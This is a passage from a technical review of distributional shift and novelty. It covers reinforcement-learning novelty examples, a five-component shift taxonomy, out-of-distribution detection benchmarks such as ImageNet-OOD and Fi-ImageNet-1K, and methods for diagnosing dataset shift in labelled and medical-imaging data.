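| Moderate change in gravity, pole length or push strength | Above zero | As good as before |
| Sideways force | Above zero | Falls as the force grows |

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the ideal total force on the cart is 2 units to the right, and the agent can only push left or right with 10 units of force. It pushes right, which misses the ideal by 8 units instead of 12. If each push actually has a strength of 12 units, pushing right is still better. But if a sideways force adds 6 units to the right, the total force will be either 16 units to the right or 4 to the left. Pushing left is now better, but an agent that doesn't know about the sideways force still pushes right.

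All these changes are concept shifts for a model that predicts the next state, but only the sideways force moves the boundary between states where pushing left is best and states where pushing right is best. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever predictions are wrong could react to any of the changes, although the agent needs to learn only about the sideways force. This result probably depends on the agent choosing only between left and right. An agent that also chose how hard to push would have to know how strong its pushes were.

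Boult and colleagues measure harm by regret, which compares the agent only with the best possible one and so misses harm that no agent could prevent. If the sideways force is stronger than the agent's push, the pole falls whatever the agent does. The best possible agent fails too, so regret is almost zero and their definition counts this as a managed novelty.

A change can also give an agent a better option without reducing its current performance. Balloch's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, describes a grid world where lava is deadly at first and later becomes safe to cross. The old route around the lava still works, but there is now a shortcut. Only some of the exploration methods he tested found it. Because an agent's actions partly determine the data it collects, an agent that always avoids lava collects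 the same data before and after the change, and neither a shift test nor a dissimilarity function applied to those data could detect the change.

### Five places where a change can start

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into its parts. If w is the world state, x the observation, a the action, w′ the next world state and r the reward, then for an agent that acts on the observation alone

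P(w, x, a, w′, r) = P(w) P(x|w) P(a|x) P(w′|w, a) P(r|w, a, w′).

A shift can start in the initial states, the observation mechanism, the *policy implementation*, the dynamics or the reward. Policy implementation covers changes in how a device runs a policy, such as storing the policy's numbers with fewer digits. Wibowo and colleagues also record when the change happens, which can be between training and use, during continued learning, or both.

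The experiments changed one component at a time in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Three standard learning algorithms were trained for 250 episodes before the change and another 150 after it. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

| Component | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shortly before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
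| Initial states | The agent starts on a different side | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Observation mechanism | The view is off by one cell in each direction | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| Policy implementation | The agent rounds the numbers it uses to choose actions | 87% | 82% | 81% |
| Dynamics | Obstacles begin to move | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| Reward | Moving costs more, while collisions and the goal count for less | 75% | 63% | 68% |

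PPO was still improving when the changes came, so its higher figures do not mean that those changes helped. Moving obstacles harmed PPO the most but, apart from rounding, harmed DQN the least. The displaced view harmed DQN the most and hardly affected PPO. Results varied a good deal between runs, but they support the advice of Wibowo and colleagues to name the component when claiming that a method is robust to shift.

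The formula does not define the boundaries between its components. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published tests and assigned a repainted background to the initial states, moving lights to the dynamics, and a displaced camera to the observation mechanism. They counted random noise added to an agent's actions as a change in dynamics, because they define a as the action before the noise is added.

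Wibowo and colleagues also exclude the case where a policy changes through learning and then visits new states, which they call an effect of learning and not a distributional shift. On this view the car on the verge has met no shift. Spencer and colleagues, who study imitation learning, count it as covariate shift when a learner's own mistakes lead it into new states. Wibowo and colleagues want to know which part of the underlying process changed, and in the car's case no part did. Someone deciding whether the old demonstrations are still good enough needs to compare the data, and those data have shifted by the broad definition of dataset shift. Wibowo and colleagues leave this gap between old data and a new policy for future work.

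### What remains for agent novelty

The five components match the three types of novelty only loosely.

| Component | Closest type | A change in this component without that novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | World novelty | The agent starts more often in a place it already knows |
| Observation mechanism | Observation novelty | The camera swaps two familiar readings |
| Dynamics | World novelty, if the world state includes physical laws | Obstacles move, but the evaluator records only positions that have all occurred before |
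| Reward | None | – |
| Policy implementation | Agent novelty | Rounding changes an action, but the agent flags nothing |

The reward has no obvious counterpart in the theory of Boult and colleagues, because they define dissimilarity and regret for a fixed task. An evaluator could include the scoring rule in the world state, but a new goal may also change which differences matter and so produce a new theory of novelty. Balloch points out that his scheme, which separates the environment from the task, can represent a change of reward, unlike that of Boult and colleagues.

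Changes in two components can also hide each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera has become mirrored, so it still sees "left" in 70% of cases. The observations alone reveal neither change. An agent that can move has an advantage over a passive camera here, because the picture shifts the wrong way when it moves, which can reveal the fault.

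Agent novelty has no component of its own in the formula of Wibowo and colleagues. The software update that made the deer camera flag familiar foxes fits under policy implementation, if we count reporting "unknown" as an action. But if the classifier starts to flag foxes because it has retrained itself on bad data, Wibowo and colleagues would see only learning, even though the flags and the agent novelty are the same. An agent can also conclude that something is new without changing its behavior. The formula has no variable for that conclusion, because it treats the agent's memory and beliefs as internal to the policy.

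The agent's state s is easy to add, as in the formula for the deer camera. Replacing P(a|x) with P(s|x) P(a|s) includes the agent's unspoken conclusion in the distribution. (An agent with a memory would also need its previous state as an input.) Probabilities can therefore express the changes that agent novelty identifies. Agent novelty adds a record of the agent's own verdict, which the five components omit and which an evaluator needs to score detection. The verdict is a poor guide to what happened in the world, since the same flag can result from a new species, a dirty lens, bad training data or nothing at all.

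### The missing measure of novelty

Much of Balloch's dissertation is about how agents adapt to novelty, yet in its conclusions he still calls for "a more complete and precise definition" of novelty. He wants researchers to quantify how environments change and by how much, to include gradual change, and to deal with other agents whose behaviour changes. His own definition covers only sudden changes that nobody could have anticipated. He also says attempts at a unified theory, including that of Boult and colleagues, have not fully reconciled interactive problems with non-interactive ones.

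Balloch uses Boult and colleagues' term "nuisance novelty" but defines it differently. He means a novelty that does not affect the best solution, while they mean one where world regret and observation regret disagree. Moderately stronger gravity in CartPole is a nuisance novelty by his definition but a managed novelty by theirs.

Balloch's grid-world tests sort changes by their effect on the length of the best solution. A *barrier* makes it longer, as when a door starts to need two keys. A *shortcut* makes it shorter, and a *delta* leaves its length the same, as when the door needs a different key. These categories show whether the best solution gets longer or shorter but not by how much, and they are a poor guide to how hard the change will be for a particular agent. For example, a delta can stop an agent completely if the agent keeps trying the old key.

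The CartPole dissimilarity gives a number, which partly meets Balloch's request. But it requires an optimal or near-optimal reference agent, which researchers can rarely build outside simple simulations. If they use another agent, the number depends on which one they choose. The measure is also asymmetric, so a change from weak to strong gravity can count as a different amount of novelty from the reverse change.

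## Checking which kind of change a test measures

Because researchers have no agreed measure of novelty, they mostly train a model on one dataset, test it on another, and report the score as a measure of its ability to handle new classes or changed conditions. The score supports that claim only if the two datasets differ in the way the researchers say.

Suppose the deer camera stores whole photographs and runs only at night. To test a wolverine detector, the ecologist mixes 100 of the camera's pictures with 100 daylight pictures of wolverines from a zoo's website. A detector that measures only brightness gets a perfect score. In the forest, it misses every wolverine because the camera photographs them at night too. If the ecologist starts running the camera by day, the detector flags every deer as a wolverine.

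*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes this fault in tests built around ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Some tests take their new classes from a narrow domain, such as close-ups of textures, and others gather pictures by a different procedure. A second fault is that known classes appear among the supposedly new ones. One test set counts pastry dough as new, although "dough" is among the 1,000 classes, so a detector that correctly treats the picture as known loses points.

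### New classes in familiar-looking pictures

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to contain new classes with as little other change as possible. They took the pictures from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which the 1,000 known classes come. They dropped every class that contains a known class or belongs to one. They also dropped all organisms, because ImageNet's hierarchy misses some of these relations, such as that cattle are herbivores. Finally, they tried to avoid classes that a model could treat as a variety of a known one. A model trained only on dogs and vehicles, for example, may learn to separate animals from vehicles, and then a cat is as much an unusual animal as a new class. After 26 hours of sorting by hand, they had 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

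They ran nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the detectors' average scores for telling new classes from known ones, where guessing scores 0.5. OpenImage-O is an older test set from another source, and ImageNet-R contains known classes in altered styles, such as drawings.

| Detector | OpenImage-O against ordinary known pictures | ImageNet-OOD against ordinary known pictures | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R |
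|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.350 |

The best newer detector beats plain confidence by 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O, but none of the nine beats it by a full point on ImageNet-OOD. Every value in the last column is below 0.5, so the detectors usually scored an altered picture of a known class as more unfamiliar than an ordinary photograph of a new one.

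ViM, ReAct and a third detector, Energy, reacted more strongly to altered pictures than to new classes even when both were equally far from the training pictures. Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure each picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K. The result suggests that the detectors react more strongly to drawings not only because drawings look less like the training pictures.

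They also ran detectors on networks with random parameters. These networks have learned no classes, so the detectors should not rate any picture as more familiar than another. As expected, the detectors scored about 0.5 on the new classes, but they flagged blurred pictures as unfamiliar and rated noisy ones as especially familiar. Part of their response to altered pictures therefore does not depend on the training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) traces a bias in several detectors to features that respond to colour, and reduces it by removing those features.

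What counts as a good score also depends on the alarm's purpose. An alarm meant to catch the classifier's mistakes must also flag misclassified pictures of known classes. In a test of this on ordinary pictures of known classes and ImageNet-OOD together, confidence scored 0.869 and Max-Logit 0.841, although Max-Logit was slightly better at detecting new classes. Max-Logit rates more of the misclassified pictures of known classes as familiar, which helps it in a test for new classes but makes it worse at detecting errors.

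### Whether a drawing of a dog should trigger the alarm

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard set of tests for detectors, say a detector should not flag altered pictures of known classes as new. Their *full-spectrum* test counts such pictures as familiar. It includes 10,000 pictures with blur, noise and similar damage, all of ImageNet-R, and a newly collected sample of the 1,000 classes. The new classes are the same as in the standard test. All methods current at the time performed much worse on this test. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses it and reports the best results for ASH, which was already in the 2023 comparison.

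*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that detectors should flag changed appearance because it can make a network unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also counts ImageNet-R as out of distribution. A detector that flags every drawing would do very well on that test and badly on the full-spectrum test. Both aims are reasonable, but readers can't interpret a score without knowing which one the test rewards.

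The usual labels, "covariate shift" for changed appearance and "semantic shift" for new classes, don't establish which kind of change a test measures. "Covariate shift" is accurate if the same P(y|x) applies to photographs and drawings, but if training contained no drawings, the covariate weights are undefined. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* adds the condition that P(x) stays about the same under semantic shift. Wolverines at the two-reading camera meet that condition, but detailed photographs of a new class usually change P(x) as well.

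The labels "near" and "far" also don't reliably show which kind of change a test measures. *COOkeD* (2025) says that near test sets contain only new classes, while far ones also change the appearance. But for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. NINCO, one of their near sets, comes from outside ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it contains hidden changes in appearance.

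The full-spectrum test is also incomplete, because it alters only the known classes. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) alter both known and new classes. They split ImageNet-1K into a known half and a new half, separating close relatives such as dalmatians (known) and Great Pyrenees (new), and then add altered pictures of both halves. All nine detectors they tried lost 3.7 to 7.3 percentage points when the altered pictures were added, but their ranking hardly changed.

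A third test by Noda and colleagues uses camera-trap pictures, with 91 known species, 90 new ones, and unfamiliar locations. NegPrompt, the best detector on the ImageNet split, scored 0.81 there but only 0.58 on this test. NegLabel, one of the weaker detectors on the ImageNet split, came first with 0.79. However, the test also counts empty frames, which camera traps record all the time, as a new class, so part of the score may reflect whether a detector notices that there is no animal.

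Two papers from 2026 show that the difficulty remains. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares altered pictures of known classes with ordinary pictures of new ones. Existing detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.69, and the paper's method reached 0.80. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, known and new classes undergo the same gradual change, such as worsening weather. Detectors that rely on information about the training distribution dropped to around 0.5. The paper's method, which follows the change from batch to batch, beat existing ones by at least nine points on ImageNet.

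### Current scores

The 2023 scores on ImageNet-OOD are out of date. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger classifier, EVA02-L, with 21 detectors and kept the best detector for each test set. The middle column shows how many new-class pictures that detector accepted as known when it was set to accept 95% of the known ones.

| Test set | New-class pictures accepted as known | Score (guessing = 0.5) |
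|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The best score on ImageNet-OOD has risen from 0.81 to 0.96, but better detection of new classes doesn't explain all of the gain. The older figure is an average over weaker networks. The newer one comes from EVA02-L, which was trained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-OOD's pictures come from that same collection, so EVA02-L had probably already been trained on many of the "new" classes with their labels.

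Rozumnyi and colleagues found images of new classes within ImageNet-1K itself. An earlier project had rechecked the labels of the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing, and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined these using reverse image search and descriptions from an AI model. They found that 962 showed a known class and 980 were undecidable. The other 655 clearly showed something outside the list, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray".

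These pictures went through the same collection process as the known ones, so a detector can't rely on a difference in source. But someone also once mistook them for a known class, which makes them unusually confusing. The high error rate could come from the shared source or from this confusion, and the comparison with other test sets doesn't separate the two.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match pictures with text. When they gave the models AI-generated names of close relatives of each known class, the best model accepted 51% of the new-class pictures as known. With the correct names of the new classes, it accepted only 6%. The model could evidently recognise most of these objects and only needed to be told that their classes were possible answers.

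### Identifying a shift from labelled data

The maker of a test can avoid some of this by building in a known shift. *SHIFT15M* (Kimura, Nakamura and Saito, 2021) provides a collection of fashion data in which the user chooses the category and size of the shift. In its experiments on predicting how many likes an outfit would get, correcting for the shift with full importance weights raised the error from 10.4 to 25.7 when the shift was small but lowered it from 48.8 to 14.5 when the shift was large.

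Most people start with two existing datasets and have to work out how they differ. If both have labels, they can use DetectShift, which Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) present in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*. It tests separately for changes in P(x, y), P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x). It measures each change by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average over new cases of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. A divergence of zero means no change, and the parts add up:

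D(x, y) = D(x) + D(y|x) = D(y) + D(x|y).

For the deer camera, with exact probabilities and natural logarithms, the divergences are:

| Change | D(x, y) | D(x) | D(y) | D(x given y) | D(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deer | 0.335 | 0.211 | 0.335 | 0 | 0.124 |
| Overlapping sizes | 0.437 | 0 | 0 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| Trigger misses half of the small-looking animals | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 |
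| Wolverines | Infinite | 0.0001 | Infinite | Undefined | Infinite |

An evaluator can identify the category of shift by finding which conditional distribution shows zero change between training and use. In prior probability shift it is the distribution of x given y, and in covariate shift it is the distribution of y given x. The method does not work for classes that were absent from training, such as wolverines, because Maia Polo and colleagues assume that everything possible in use was possible in training. An evaluator therefore has to set new classes aside before running the tests.

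With real data, the method works as follows:

1. Mix the two datasets and train a classifier to tell which one each case came from. Its odds, adjusted for the sizes of the datasets, estimate the ratio of new to old probability. Do this with x and y together, with x alone and with y alone.
2. Average the logarithm of the ratio over new cases held back from training. Subtract to get the two conditional divergences.
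3. To test for a change in P(x, y), P(x) or P(y), shuffle the "old" and "new" tags many times and see how often chance gives a divergence as large. For P(x|y), shuffle only among cases with the same label.
4. For P(y|x), replace the new labels with random draws from a model that predicts y from x, and compare the results in the same way.

The false alarm rate stays within the chosen limit for the first three tests, and for P(x|y) if the labels are discrete. For P(y|x), the rate depends on how good the predictive model is.

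In one experiment, the old data were MNIST digits, and the new data mixed in more and more digits from another collection, USPS. The tests found changes in P(x) and P(x|y) but not in P(y) or P(y|x). Maia Polo and colleagues therefore applied covariate weights, which made a simple classifier more accurate. This supports their diagnosis of covariate shift, but each test used only about 310 images and could easily have missed a small change in P(y|x).

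Maia Polo and colleagues also followed Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, which showed whether each borrower fell behind on a debt within three months. The distribution of borrowers' features, P(x), drifted throughout. From February 2020, when the three-month window reached into the pandemic, more of the total shift came from P(y) and P(y|x). They suspect that banks' relief measures changed who fell behind.

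### Telling a new scanner from a sicker population

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* describes a method that doesn't need labels for new scans, which hospitals often lack. It compares new images with a reference set using two kinds of test. One compares the diagnostic model's outputs and mainly detects changes in prevalence. The other compares image features from a network trained without labels and mainly detects changes in appearance. With 250 mammogram exams, for example, the output test detected only 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all of the feature tests detected at least 80%.

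If either test finds a shift, the method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the reference set to match it, and compares the features again. If the features no longer differ, the method reports prevalence shift. If they still differ, it reports a change of appearance, and also reports prevalence shift if resampling removed a difference in the outputs.

On chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified scanner changes 89% of the time with 500 X-rays or retinal photographs, or 250 mammogram exams. It identified mixtures of the two 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

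Because unlabelled inputs alone can't show which kind of shift has occurred, as established earlier, the method has to assume that a change of appearance leaves traces that no mix of the old classes could produce. Detailed scans often contain such traces, but simple readings may not. When the deer camera's trigger misses half of the small-looking animals, 73.4% of the pictures show large-looking ones. The method would estimate that 79% of the animals are deer, when the true share is 72%. After resampling to match that estimate, it would find no remaining difference and report prevalence shift, even though the trigger caused the change.

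Even when it works, the method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, because both change how the images look. Hospital records of scanner types and patients' ages can help separate the two. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* describes another approach that aligns a model's predictions on new images with those on a reference set. Researchers designed it to correct for scanner changes, but it can also detect changes in prevalence.

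### When nobody can inspect the training data

All these methods compare new data with a known reference. Large models often learn from billions of web pages or pictures, and their makers may not disclose which. If they don't, we can't measure a shift from the training distribution or keep an experience record, which requires a list of the data the model has been given.

For CLIP, a model that learned to match web pictures with captions, the usual solution is to redefine "out of distribution". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) calls a picture out of distribution if its class is missing from the user's list, whatever CLIP saw in training. If the user lists only deer and foxes, a wolverine is out of distribution even if CLIP has seen thousands of them. This definition is clear and useful, but it depends on what the user lists, not on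 what is new to the model.

Results can still depend on the hidden training data. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that the source of the training pictures affected detection more than their number. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained CLIP further with 15 million pictures as examples of the unknown. CLIP had already learned from the same pictures, and the paper suggests that training it to treat them as unknown damaged what it had learned.

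*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that even after copies of the test pictures were removed from CLIP's training set, many other drawings and paintings remained, so drawings were not an unfamiliar style. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends testing on specialised pictures instead, such as pathology slides and satellite images. Noda and colleagues found that CLIP-based detectors scored only 0.51 to 0.56 on satellite images. But a low score shows only that a model can't separate the classes, and the model may still have seen such pictures in training.

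Papers on language models use several definitions:

- *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, defines out-of-distribution data as statistically different from the training data. This is the traditional meaning, but a user can't check it without access to those data.
- *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compares prompts with a reference set of prompts. In one task the reference passages have 10 to 64 words, and a passage of 128 words counts as out of distribution.
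- *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on children's stories without typing errors, then adding errors to the test stories.

Only the last of the three approaches creates a known difference from training, though its results may not carry over to larger models. A company that runs a large model can also log the prompts it receives and compare them month to month, or start an experience record on the first day of use. Either method would show changes since the model's release, but not how far the prompts are from the training data.

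### Six questions about a claimed novelty

Anyone who reads that a system handled, missed or caused a novelty can ask:

1. **Which variables does the description include?** The disease was invisible until health became a variable.
2. **What is the comparison?** It may be a training distribution, an experience record, a class list or last month's data.
3. **Whose viewpoint is it?** Something can be new in the world, in the sensor's output or to the agent.
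4. **Is the support the same?** If not, weights and Bayes corrections fail for whatever was missing from training.
5. **Is the claim about one case or a population?** A single wolverine can establish a new species, but it takes a batch of pictures to show that deer have become rarer.
6. **Would a different answer change the response?** If not, the choice of term can wait.

Fi-ImageNet-1K is a good test of these questions, because its pictures are new in one sense and entirely ordinary in another.

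| Question | Answer for Fi-ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|
| Variables | The picture and its class, with the corrected labels |
| Comparison | The list of 1,000 classes, not the pictures used in training |
| Viewpoint | The human annotators'. The best classifier trained on the 1,000 classes still accepts 64% of the pictures as known |
| Support | New classes by the list, but training probably contained similar objects under wrong labels |
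| One case or many | Annotators judged each picture separately. Nothing suggests that such pictures are more common than in training |
| Response | Different from the response to a change in the world |

The 655 pictures are 1.3% of the validation set. If the roughly 1.2 million training pictures have the same error rate, about 16,000 of them also show something outside the list. The training and validation sets would then have the same distribution, and the shift would appear only when Rozumnyi and colleagues put the 655 pictures in a separate test set. These pictures cover 522 classes, so most show rare objects, like the rare species in the forest.

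The benchmark therefore measures well whether a model can reject close relatives of its known classes, but it doesn't measure how the model performs when the world changes. A developer whose model scores badly should correct the training labels and give the model a way to answer "none of these". Monitoring for a shift would not help, because these objects were probably in the data from the start.
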